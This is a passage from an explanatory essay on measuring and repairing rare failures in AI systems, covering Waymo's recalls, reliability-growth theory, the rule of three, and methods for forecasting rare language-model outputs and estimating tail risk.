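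For very rare failures, errors that the runs share limit how much voting can help. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 episodes, and 99% of those failures are bad luck while 1% come from inputs that it always gets wrong. A vote of three runs cuts the bad-luck failures to about three in 100 million episodes. The inputs that it always gets wrong still cause one failure per million episodes, and adding more runs won't reduce that.

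## How to tell the causes apart, and whether repairs end the failures

The right remedy depends on the cause. A company can reduce chance failures by running the system several times and taking the majority answer, and it can withdraw a faulty update, but neither step helps a car that always misreads a certain kind of road closure. Engineers can often find the cause by feeding the inputs recorded during the failure to the software again and changing one thing at a time.

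### Replaying one failure

Engineers first rerun the recorded situation, x, many times on the same version, v, so that only chance, z, varies. They then repeat the test on the previous version. Finally, they return to v and make small changes to x.

Suppose a robotaxi has driven into a lane closed off with cones, a mistake its fleet makes at about one closure in 100,000. The engineers rerun the recording 1,000 times in a simulator, with new random draws and sensor noise each time, and the car enters the lane in 400 runs. Chance played some part, since the car stayed out in the other 600, but it can't be the whole explanation. If this closure had been like any other, the car would almost certainly have stayed out in all 1,000 runs.

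On the previous version, the car enters the lane in 390 of 1,000 runs. Two such counts typically differ by about 20 by chance, so the update did not cause the failure. The engineers then change the conditions one at a time. The car enters the lane in 395 runs on a dry road and in 410 without the truck ahead, but in none when the cones stand at their usual spacing. The failure therefore depends on the wide gap between the cones, not on the weather or the truck.

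The engineers also check whether the failures come from a rare situation or from errors on a common input. They search the fleet's logs and find gaps that wide at 3 in 100,000 closures. If the car enters 40% of them, they account for 1.2 entries per 100,000 closures, close to the fleet's normal rate. The rare spacing therefore explains nearly all failures of this kind.

If the cause were an error on a common input, the car would again fail in many runs on both versions, but almost any small change, even moving the camera a few centimeters, would make the failure disappear. The logs would also contain thousands of closures that the car had handled well and that the engineers could not tell apart from this one.

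### When two causes are both needed

Now suppose another car enters a closed lane on a wet night, a week after an update. The engineers run all four combinations of version and road surface 1,000 times each and count the entries:

| Version | Wet road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| New | 380 | 3 |
| Previous | 4 | 2 |

Removing either the update or the wet road prevents about 99% of the failures, so nobody can divide the blame between them into percentages that add up to 100. An engineer who varied only one factor would blame that factor and be partly right. The company can choose which factor to remove, and it might keep its cars off wet roads for a week rather than lose the update's other improvements.

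Waymo's school-bus fault had the same structure, since NHTSA ties it to both particular software releases and "certain circumstances" on the road. Engineers can easily test two factors in combination, but ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, so they usually need a good guess about which ones to test.

### What a replay can miss

A replay can reproduce only the conditions that somebody recorded. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* notes that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer were doing. For a chatbot, those conditions include the server that handled the request and the other requests in its batch. For an office agent, they include web pages and files that may have changed since. The company also needs a working copy of the old version,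 including the model's weights, all its settings and the surrounding code.

Missing records make a negative result ambiguous. If the car had entered the lane in none of the 1,000 reruns, the original failure might have been a very unlikely chance event, because a failure with a 1-in-100,000 chance would show up in 1,000 reruns only about 1% of the time. Or the recording might have lacked whatever caused the failure. More reruns can help only with the first possibility.

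Replaying a drive is harder than repeating a single question to a chatbot, because the recording contains only what the cameras saw from the path the car actually took. Suppose the car brakes at 3 meters per second squared in the replay, where the original car kept its speed. Two seconds later it is 6 meters behind its recorded position, so the cones should appear in a different place in every image, and the driver behind should have reacted. The simulator has to generate the new images and the other driver's reaction. Engineers can avoid this by feeding the software the original recording and checking only what it would do at each moment, but that test is valid only up to the first action that differs. After that, they need the simulator, and the result is only as good as its models of sensors and other drivers.

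Replaying an agent's run has the same difficulty. If the agent words an email differently, a simulated colleague has to write a new reply, and the rest of the workday may change for reasons unrelated to the original failure.

### Failures that come in clusters

The dates and places of failures can also point to a cause, even without a replay. The random draws in one car are independent of those in another, so failures due to chance alone should be scattered.

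Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones in spring 2026 were not independent of one another. NHTSA lists one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. If 13 entries had occurred independently over those 38 days, the chance of seven or more on any one day would have been about one in two million. Something the cars shared must have raised the risk, most likely a closure that several of them met, together with the software they all ran. Which cars went in may still have been a matter of chance. To find out, one would need to know how many Waymo cars passed the same cones that day and stayed in the open lanes.

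Failures that begin in several cities at once, within days of a release, suggest that the update caused them. Failures concentrated among a few users suggest a cause like the sticky routing in Anthropic's service. A cluster also carries less information than its size suggests. The 13 entries, for example, came from only three days and perhaps only a few closures.

### The dispute over repair

Once engineers know the cause, they can usually repair it. Whether repairs will eventually end the failures is more controversial.

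Optimists point to the size of the fleet and its shared software. A service with 500,000 rides a week encounters a fault that occurs once in a million rides about every two weeks, and one repair then protects every car. Human drivers cannot pass on their lessons this way. Pessimists apply Koopman's heavy-tail argument to repair and reply that the remaining faults are too numerous, and each too rare, to be fixed this way. The same fleet would encounter a fault that occurs once in 100 million rides only about every four years, and there could be thousands of such faults.

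Evidence that ordinary software contains many faults that rarely surface dates back to 1984, when Edward Adams of IBM analyzed how often individual faults in the company's large systems caused trouble for customers. More than 60% of the faults would each surface only about once in thousands of years of use. Most of the benefit of repair came from fixing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which customers ran into early in the software's life. Taking into account that repairs can introduce new faults, Adams concluded that once a program had some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to fix most of the remaining faults only after they caused trouble than to install every fix in advance.

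These data support the optimists about the first repairs, which removed most of the trouble, and the pessimists about the later ones, which achieved little. They also show why small faults matter more across a large fleet than for a single customer. A fault that surfaces once in 5,000 years of use will surface about twice a year if 10,000 machines run the program.

### A ceiling on the remaining failure rate

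*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a simple theorem on how much repair can achieve under favorable conditions. The theorem concerns a program that starts with N faults, where engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure.

Suppose that one fault causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it has not yet appeared after T hours is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Only a fault that has not appeared can still cause failures, so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is

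λ e^(−λT)

Nobody knows λ, but we can find the value that makes this contribution largest. Its derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT)(1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. At that value the contribution is 1/(eT), and no fault can contribute more. Adding up all N faults gives

expected failure rate after T hours ≤ N / (eT)

With 100 faults and 1,000,000 hours, the ceiling is 100 / 2,718,000, or about 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours.

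The ceiling exists because faults that appear often are soon removed, and faults that hardly ever appear cause few failures. After a million hours, a fault that appears every 10,000 hours has almost certainly been removed. One that appears every 100 million hours has a 99% chance of remaining but adds only 0.001 failures per 100,000 hours. The worst case is a fault that appears about once in a million hours, which has a 37% chance of remaining and adds 0.037 failures per 100,000 hours.

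For a fleet, T is the total driving time of all the cars. If 4,000 cars each drive 15 hours a day, they reach a million hours in 17 days. After a year they have driven 22 million hours, and the ceiling for 100 faults has fallen to 0.17 failures per 100,000 hours, which still allows about one failure every ten days across the fleet. A fleet ten times as large would have one-tenth the ceiling per hour but could have just as many failures in total. The same can happen when a language model improves and more people use it.

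The theorem's result depends on N, so it does not settle the dispute. In the second of Koopman's two imaginary fleets, with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the ceiling after a billion miles is 37 surprises per million miles, but that fleet had only one per million miles before any repairs. Bishop and Bloomfield describe an extreme case, an infinite number of infinitely small faults, in which repairs never lower the failure rate. Engineers can estimate N for conventional programs from the amount of code. They have no comparable count for a neural network, because its errors are not in separate lines that someone can correct one by one.

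### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that people keep using the software in the same way, that engineers find and remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that a repair neither adds new faults nor changes how often the old ones appear. Bishop and Bloomfield work out what happens when each assumption fails.

The failure rate can jump when use changes. When a program enters a new mode of use, its T for that mode starts at zero. Once it has covered all the modes, the original ceiling applies again.

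If engineers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the ceiling is d times as high. Needing three failures per fault would raise it from 3.7 to about 11 per 100,000 hours.

A faulty repair or an upgrade can add a fault that has had little time to appear. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that the effect of each new fault fades with use, so the long-term prediction still holds. But a company that keeps issuing updates keeps adding new faults. Suppose the fleet drives a million hours between releases and each release adds one fault. After 26 releases, the 100 original faults can contribute at most 0.14 failures per 100,000 hours. The 26 new faults can contribute the same amount, because the latest has had only a million hours to appear, the one before it two million, and so on. From then on, the new faults can contribute more than the old ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate no longer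 falls toward zero.

The theory did fairly well against real data. In an experiment on three programs with 31 known faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the theory's minimum. The one that fell far short came from a fault that a repair had introduced. Telephone switching equipment in the field sometimes ran for more than ten times the minimum between failures. Its reliability dropped again late in the study, apparently because new switches were going into service at sites with different configurations or patterns of use. A robotaxi company should expect a similar drop when it opens in a new city.

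In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield extended the theory to the worst-case probability that a program will run for a further period without failing.

### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in three areas in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In all six April 2026 incidents, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

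On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes differently, by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from their own. Waymo told NHTSA that the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Koopman says the seven include a widely publicized ride that involved a police chase. That ride matches Slade's account.

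The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Between June 16 and June 29 it installed software that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Remote assistants could also do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25.

The entries into closed lanes also resumed after a repair. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes marked closed by cones. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing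 traffic with a rolling roadblock. California imposed its freeway ban on November 11, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026).

On November 19 Waymo filed the second recall, number 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final repair yet and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. According to Claims Journal, the company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

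By June, Koopman had argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had three times made a quick fix, kept driving, and then had more incidents, first with floods and school buses and then with construction zones. He doubts that any company can track all real-world hazards closely enough to steer its cars around them. He also asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles everything from sensor data to driving, has made repairs harder. The autumn entries strengthen his case because they followed a full recall repair.

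But they don't show that the remaining faults are too rare to find. Waymo had found this problem by April, and it came back twice in a similar form. If all these entries count as one fault, the assumption that failed was that repairs are perfect. But the entries may involve more than one fault. A car that misses a ramp sign and a car that steers between cones could have separate faults, in which case the April repair may have fixed only the first. Closures also differ in their signs, cones and lighting, so "closed freeway lane" could cover many rare kinds of situation. Each of these readings fits the published dates and counts.

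The optimists can answer that use of the cars changed between spring and autumn. By November, freeway driving had spread to five of Waymo's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The second recall also included a sixth-generation driving system that the June recall had not covered. The 13 spring entries fell within 38 days, and the 11 autumn ones within 40. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles per day in the autumn, entries per mile fell by about 60%. If the mileage had not grown, they fell by only 20%, which is far too small a change to distinguish from chance with so few incidents. The calculation needs Waymo's freeway mileage, and the spring restrictions complicate it further. Engineers could learn more by running the October recordings on the software from before June, to see whether the repair had made those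 entries less likely or had no effect on them.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's repair for collisions with gates and chains seems to have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes sixteen such collisions, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA cited seven of them, which happened between December 2022 and April 2024, when it questioned the company. Waymo disclosed the other nine, the last of which happened on December 11, 2024. The cars had either detected the barrier badly or responded badly after detecting it.

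Waymo had already identified the problem and was improving the software in steps when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. Waymo released the key update on November 7, and the whole fleet had it by December 26. The company reported that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The formal recall of 1,212 vehicles came in May 2025, when every car already had the new software.

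The dates support the company's claim. The nine additional collisions took place over about nine and a half months. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about four more between December 26 and the filing of the recall on May 12, but the notice lists none. If the notice is complete up to that date, the chance of no collisions in that period would have been only about 1.4% had the cars not improved. The December 11 collision is not evidence against the repair, because some cars were still waiting for the new software.

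This success still took two years and at least 16 collisions, so engineers don't always remove a fault the first time it appears. The task may also have been easier than handling a freeway closure. A gate is a solid object across the car's path, and the right response is nearly always to stop. At a freeway closure, the car has to work out from signs and cones, at high speed, which part of an otherwise open road it may no longer use.

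The months without a collision after December are informative only because collisions had been fairly frequent. If they had averaged one every two years, there would have been about an 83% chance of seeing none in those four and a half months, even if the repair had done nothing.

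## How much testing a very low failure rate needs

A record without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but halving that limit takes a record twice as long. For failures as rare as a fatal crash, even a large fleet needs more than a year of driving before the limit is low enough to be useful.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent episodes without failing, and each one carried the same chance r of failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − r)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of r that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

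(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = −2.996. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so the 95% upper bound is

r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a company that has completed 10,000 rides without a failure can reject failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. It needs 900,000 such rides to show that a failure occurs on fewer than 1 ride in 300,000, which is roughly how often a Waymo ride would involve an injury crash.

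The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A system that fails on average once in n episodes still has a 37% chance of no failures in n episodes, so its record may look the same as that of a system that never fails.

One failure raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If a company repairs the fault and leaves the failure out, it should also restart the count of episodes, because the earlier ones tested different software.

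### Deaths per mile

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

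Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance of no deaths is 74%. Small improvements take far longer to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars.

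The human rate also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, 224 million clean miles would be enough, because the test requires fewer miles when the human rate is higher.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. Over those miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars would have had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, compared with a little over 1,000 for human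 drivers.

Waymo calculates the human figure from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. The figure covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Since busy districts have more crashes per mile, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the total, so the collision adds two to the human count. Counting it once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

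Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for injury crashes that police never learn about, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Robotaxi companies must report all of theirs. Through December 2025, the adjusted human benchmark was 3.90 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate was 0.71, which is 82% lower. Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would still have been about 73% lower.

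For common crashes, this evidence is strong. Chance typically shifts a count of 180 by about 13, far less than the gap of 841. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison using crashes serious enough for a police report. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS reported that Waymo's rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

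The gain varies widely by type of crash. Through December 2025, Waymo's cars had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicted 262. For rear-end injury crashes, the figures were 57 and 102. Better software has a limited ability to prevent crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind.

The benchmark represents the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles those people drive. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. It also covers only surface streets, so it cannot be used to compare Waymo with human drivers on freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones.

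### Serious injuries and deaths

The evidence is weaker for more serious crashes because there are fewer of them. Through December 2025, Waymo's cars had been in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 38 at the benchmark rate. A count of three is compatible with an expected count of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 77%, which is still a large improvement, to 98%.

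Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in these crashes in Los Angeles, where it had none in 37.9 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.08 per million miles. The benchmark there is 0.15, so the data support a reduction of at least 47%. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes in 5.4 million miles, and typical drivers would have had about 1.2. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as those drivers, they would have had a 30% chance of having none. Atlanta's injury crashes are more informative because there were enough of them to establish an 86% reduction.

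Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths alone. In March 2026, with 170.7 million miles on record, it said it had not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The additional 100 million miles may not be enough either. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the full distance, which is about enough for the rule of three to show a lower rate, but only if Waymo's count is zero. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if another driver had caused it.

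The national death rate is also a questionable standard for city robotaxis because it includes rural highways. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. If fewer people die per mile on the streets where its cars operate, the company needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Waymo does have indirect evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and put its software in the place of each driver involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This makes a large reduction in deaths plausible. But the test covers only crashes that human drivers had, and a robotaxi could cause a death in a way that no human driver would.

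### A record spread over many software versions

The 271 million miles come from many software releases. Waymo pools them because dividing the miles by release would leave too few in each group, and it notes that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, such as automatic braking from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the whole service's effect on road safety, but less useful for judging the safety of a car that received new software last week.

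Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a release that stays in service for eight weeks covers about 32 million miles. At the current rate, it would have about 21 injury crashes, compared with about 120 under the benchmark. That is enough data to show that the release is much better than human drivers at avoiding common crashes. But even if nobody dies during those eight weeks, the upper bound on its death rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human rate. The fleet needs about 69 weeks to drive 275 million miles, and by then that release will have been out of service for more than a year.

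Miles driven on older releases still provide some evidence about a new one, because each release keeps most of what came before it. How much weight to give them is a matter of engineering judgment. The release that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses followed releases with a good record and still added a new failure. For this reason, Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before it goes out, using simulation, other tests and a written safety case rather than the crash statistics. A safety case is a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

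### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter standard. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets that standard.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, starts with how long such a test would take. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers running continuously 34 years.

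They also argued that engineers can't avoid this long test by having separate teams write two programs for the same task, with either able to take over if the other fails. If each program fails in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together in only about one hour out of a billion. But experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the programs fail together, and at such low rates that takes as long as the original test.

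Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how confident someone should be in the next s hours after t hours without failure. Suppose that every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible at the start. After t clean hours, the probability density of λ is t e^(−λt), and a system with rate λ gets through another s hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging over all values of λ gives

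P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be 99.9999% confident that the system won't fail during a ten-hour flight, an airline would need about 10 million hours of operation without a failure.

Someone with good reason to trust the software before testing could start from a more favorable assumption and would need fewer hours, but most of the confidence would then come from that earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice and experience with similar products, and found none that could justify a claimed failure rate as low as one in a billion.

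Under their argument, testing could still show that robotaxis meet the human standard. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. Waymo's fleet can drive the miles needed to test for the human rate in little more than a year, but would need about 360 years for the aviation limit. Those miles are driven with paying passengers on public roads, so a company can collect enough evidence about deaths only by exposing the public to the risk it is trying to measure.

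### What clustered failures do to the bounds

All these calculations treat episodes as independent, but cars that share software and roads can fail together. If a fleet gives 70,000 rides a day and completes 100 days, or 7 million rides, without a certain kind of failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43 failures per million rides. But if this failure occurs only when something affects many cars at once, as when seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day, the relevant sample is 100 days rather than 7 million rides. Such events could then occur on up to 3% of days. With seven failures on each of those days, the rate could be as high as 3 per million rides, seven times the first limit.

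More generally, if failures come in groups with an average size of c, the upper bound after a clean record is

r ≈ 3c/n

A company that has seen no failures has no data on c, so it has to estimate c from other kinds of failure or from how its cars are deployed.

Clusters also make estimates based on observed failures less precise. Twelve independent failures are compatible with an expected number between 6 and 21. If the twelve occurred in four groups of three, the range widens to between 3 and 31.

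This matters little for Waymo's injury statistics, since two of its cars rarely crash in the same incident, but it matters much more for floods, road closures and faulty updates. It also means that similar miles provide less evidence. A fleet that drives 100 million miles in one dry summer has not been tested in winter storms, however many cars it has. Waymo notes that its main cities have no appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark covers snowy conditions.

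### Measuring how close each query comes to failure

Counting failures discards information about how likely each failure was. A language model that gives a safe answer may have been very unlikely to give a bad one, or it may have had a 5% chance of doing so, but both cases are counted as a success.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model's answer would show the unwanted behavior. Sampling many answers to the same query is the most direct way to measure p, but it takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, they instead chose one specific bad answer and read its probability directly from the model.

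They then look only at the highest values of p, since the worst queries usually account for most of the risk. Each p becomes a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Let ψ(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that for large n the points lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

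Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries they expect in use.

The line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%, though the test may not have produced any failures. Between the two, −ln p falls by a quarter. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a failure probability above 0.56%, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 2.1%.

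Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used a test of 900 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If none of the 900 queries had produced a failure, counting failures alone could have shown only that the average failure rate was below about 1 in 300.

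Across all the models and test sizes tried, 72% of forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ten, underestimated it in 72%.

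They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment, which can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same mix as those in the test. A company can approximate this by testing on samples of past conversations, but people find new uses for a model, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The forecasts also assume that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. This is plausible when the worst queries are more extreme versions of ones already in the test, but much less so when one query in a million belongs to a separate kind that the model always gets wrong, because 900 ordinary queries may show no sign of it. The method is therefore better at forecasting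 chance failures than failures in rare, hidden situations. Even the largest forecasts covered only about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while large services answer billions a day.

### Simulating dangerous cases more often

Robotaxi companies can get more information from each test by choosing which situations to simulate. With ordinary random tests, nearly every run is uneventful. Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the failure rate is

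r = E_q[ I(x) · p(x)/q(x) ]

where I(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) reduces the weight of situations that the test includes too often.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates the method with a car that is following another too closely when the car ahead brakes hard. Suppose this situation arises on one drive in 100,000, and the software crashes in 10% of those cases. The true rate is then one crash in a million drives, so seeing 100 crashes would take about 100 million random simulations. Engineers could instead run 10,000 simulations and put this situation in half of them. They would see about 500 crashes, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives one in a million, with a typical error of about 4%.

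Engineers first have to find the dangerous situations. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, uses a statistical model to predict the results of untested situations and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It then uses the model to choose new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where a result is most informative. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, this approach gave steadier estimates and tighter upper bounds than random testing.

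DNV keeps part of the test random in case the model has missed a dangerous region. In the braking example, that leaves 5,000 ordinary drives. If none of them fails, then by the rule of three, the failure rate from causes that nobody targeted could still be as high as six per 10,000 drives, which is 600 times the estimated rate. Importance sampling is therefore much better at measuring a known danger than at ruling out an unknown one. The estimate also depends on a realistic simulator and on knowing how often people brake that hard.

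It is hard to make a language model produce rare behavior often enough to study without distorting that behavior. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on a small open model. The researchers sampled a billion answers to 20 prompts, so they knew almost exactly how often the model produced behaviors such as profanity, and what those answers looked like. No method both took little computation and closely reproduced the answers the model gives on its own. Instructions that asked for the behavior took little computation, but the resulting answers differed from the model's usual examples of it. Fine-tuning the model on real examples came closer, but collecting them took millions of ordinary samples for the rarest behaviors.

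### Estimating risk from a network's internals

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit research group Alignment Research Center, proposes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes it. Researchers would describe the likely inputs as a probability distribution, calculate approximately how each layer of the network changes that distribution, and use the result to estimate what share of outputs would be catastrophic.

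In the simplest version, researchers treat the distribution at every layer as a bell curve in many dimensions, specified by the averages of the internal numbers and how they vary together. If an output has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a value above 5 is catastrophic, the bell curve gives a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million for a catastrophic output, even if nobody has observed one. But a real network's outputs need not follow a bell curve, and an approximation that is good near the average can be wrong by a factor of thousands 5 standard deviations away.

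Another version breaks the internal numbers down into features, patterns that switch on for particular kinds of input. Suppose that a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once and that each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01 to the 20th power, or 10^−40. Butler and Finelli rejected the same assumption of independence for separately written programs. If one input in a million is an unusual request that activates all 20 features, the true probability is 10^−6. The researchers therefore need to find the connections between features, including those that matter only on inputs they have never seen.

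The center acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. The methods also require a program that reliably recognizes catastrophic outputs, which the center does not know how to build.

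## What a fleet-wide rate tells one user

Even an exactly measured failure rate is an average over everyone's rides. We can use it to predict how many failures a fleet will have, but one person's risk may be far above or below it.

### What follows from the average alone

If a robotaxi service averages 1 failure per 10,000 rides, and each of its 10,000 customers takes two rides a day, or 730 a year, the service provides 7.3 million rides a year with 730 expected failures. That total is the same even if a few customers face most of the risk or many cars fail at once, because it is the sum of the expected failures on each ride.

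The fleet-wide rate is enough to price insurance. If a failure costs $2,000 on average, the service needs 20 cents from each ride to pay for them all, and the insurer doesn't have to know who will make the claims. To decide how much money to hold in reserve, the insurer also needs to know whether failures cluster. The number of failures per year typically varies by about 27 if they are independent, and by about 85 if they come in groups of ten.

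We can also use averages to compare two services, provided they operate in similar conditions. Suppose service A has 0.8 failures per 10,000 rides on dry roads and 4 on wet roads, while service B has 0.6 and 3. If 5% of A's rides and 40% of B's are on wet roads, the overall rates are 0.96 for A and 1.56 for B, so B looks much worse even though it has a lower failure rate on both kinds of road.

### The same average with unequal risks

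If every ride carries the same risk, each customer's chance of at least one failure in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^730 = 7.0%

Now suppose that 99% of customers face only 0.5 failures per 10,000 rides and the other 1% face 50.5, perhaps because the cars misread a junction on their street. The average is still 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50.5 = 1 per 10,000. But the chance of a failure within a year is about 3.6% for most customers and 97.5% for the other 100. Those 100 average 3.7 failures each and account for just over half of all failures. The sticky routing in Anthropic's chatbot service concentrated bad answers on a few users in much the same way.

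Customers can learn little about their own risk from their own rides. By the rule of three, 700 rides without a failure show only that a customer's failure rate is below about 0.43%, which is 43 times the average. Someone with ten times the average risk would still have a 50% chance of completing 700 rides without a failure.

The record would be more useful to a customer who knew that there were exactly two groups. A high-risk customer has only a 3% chance of 700 clean rides, so after that many, the customer's probability of being in the high-risk group would fall from 1% to 0.03%. If the first ride failed, that probability would rise to about 50%. Real customers don't know how the risk is spread, and a clean record on one street is not much help to someone who moves to another.

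The company can find out more because it can compare customers. If all 10,000 had the same risk, it would expect fewer than one to have three or more failures in a year. If they fall into the two groups, it would expect about 70.

### Choosing a reference class

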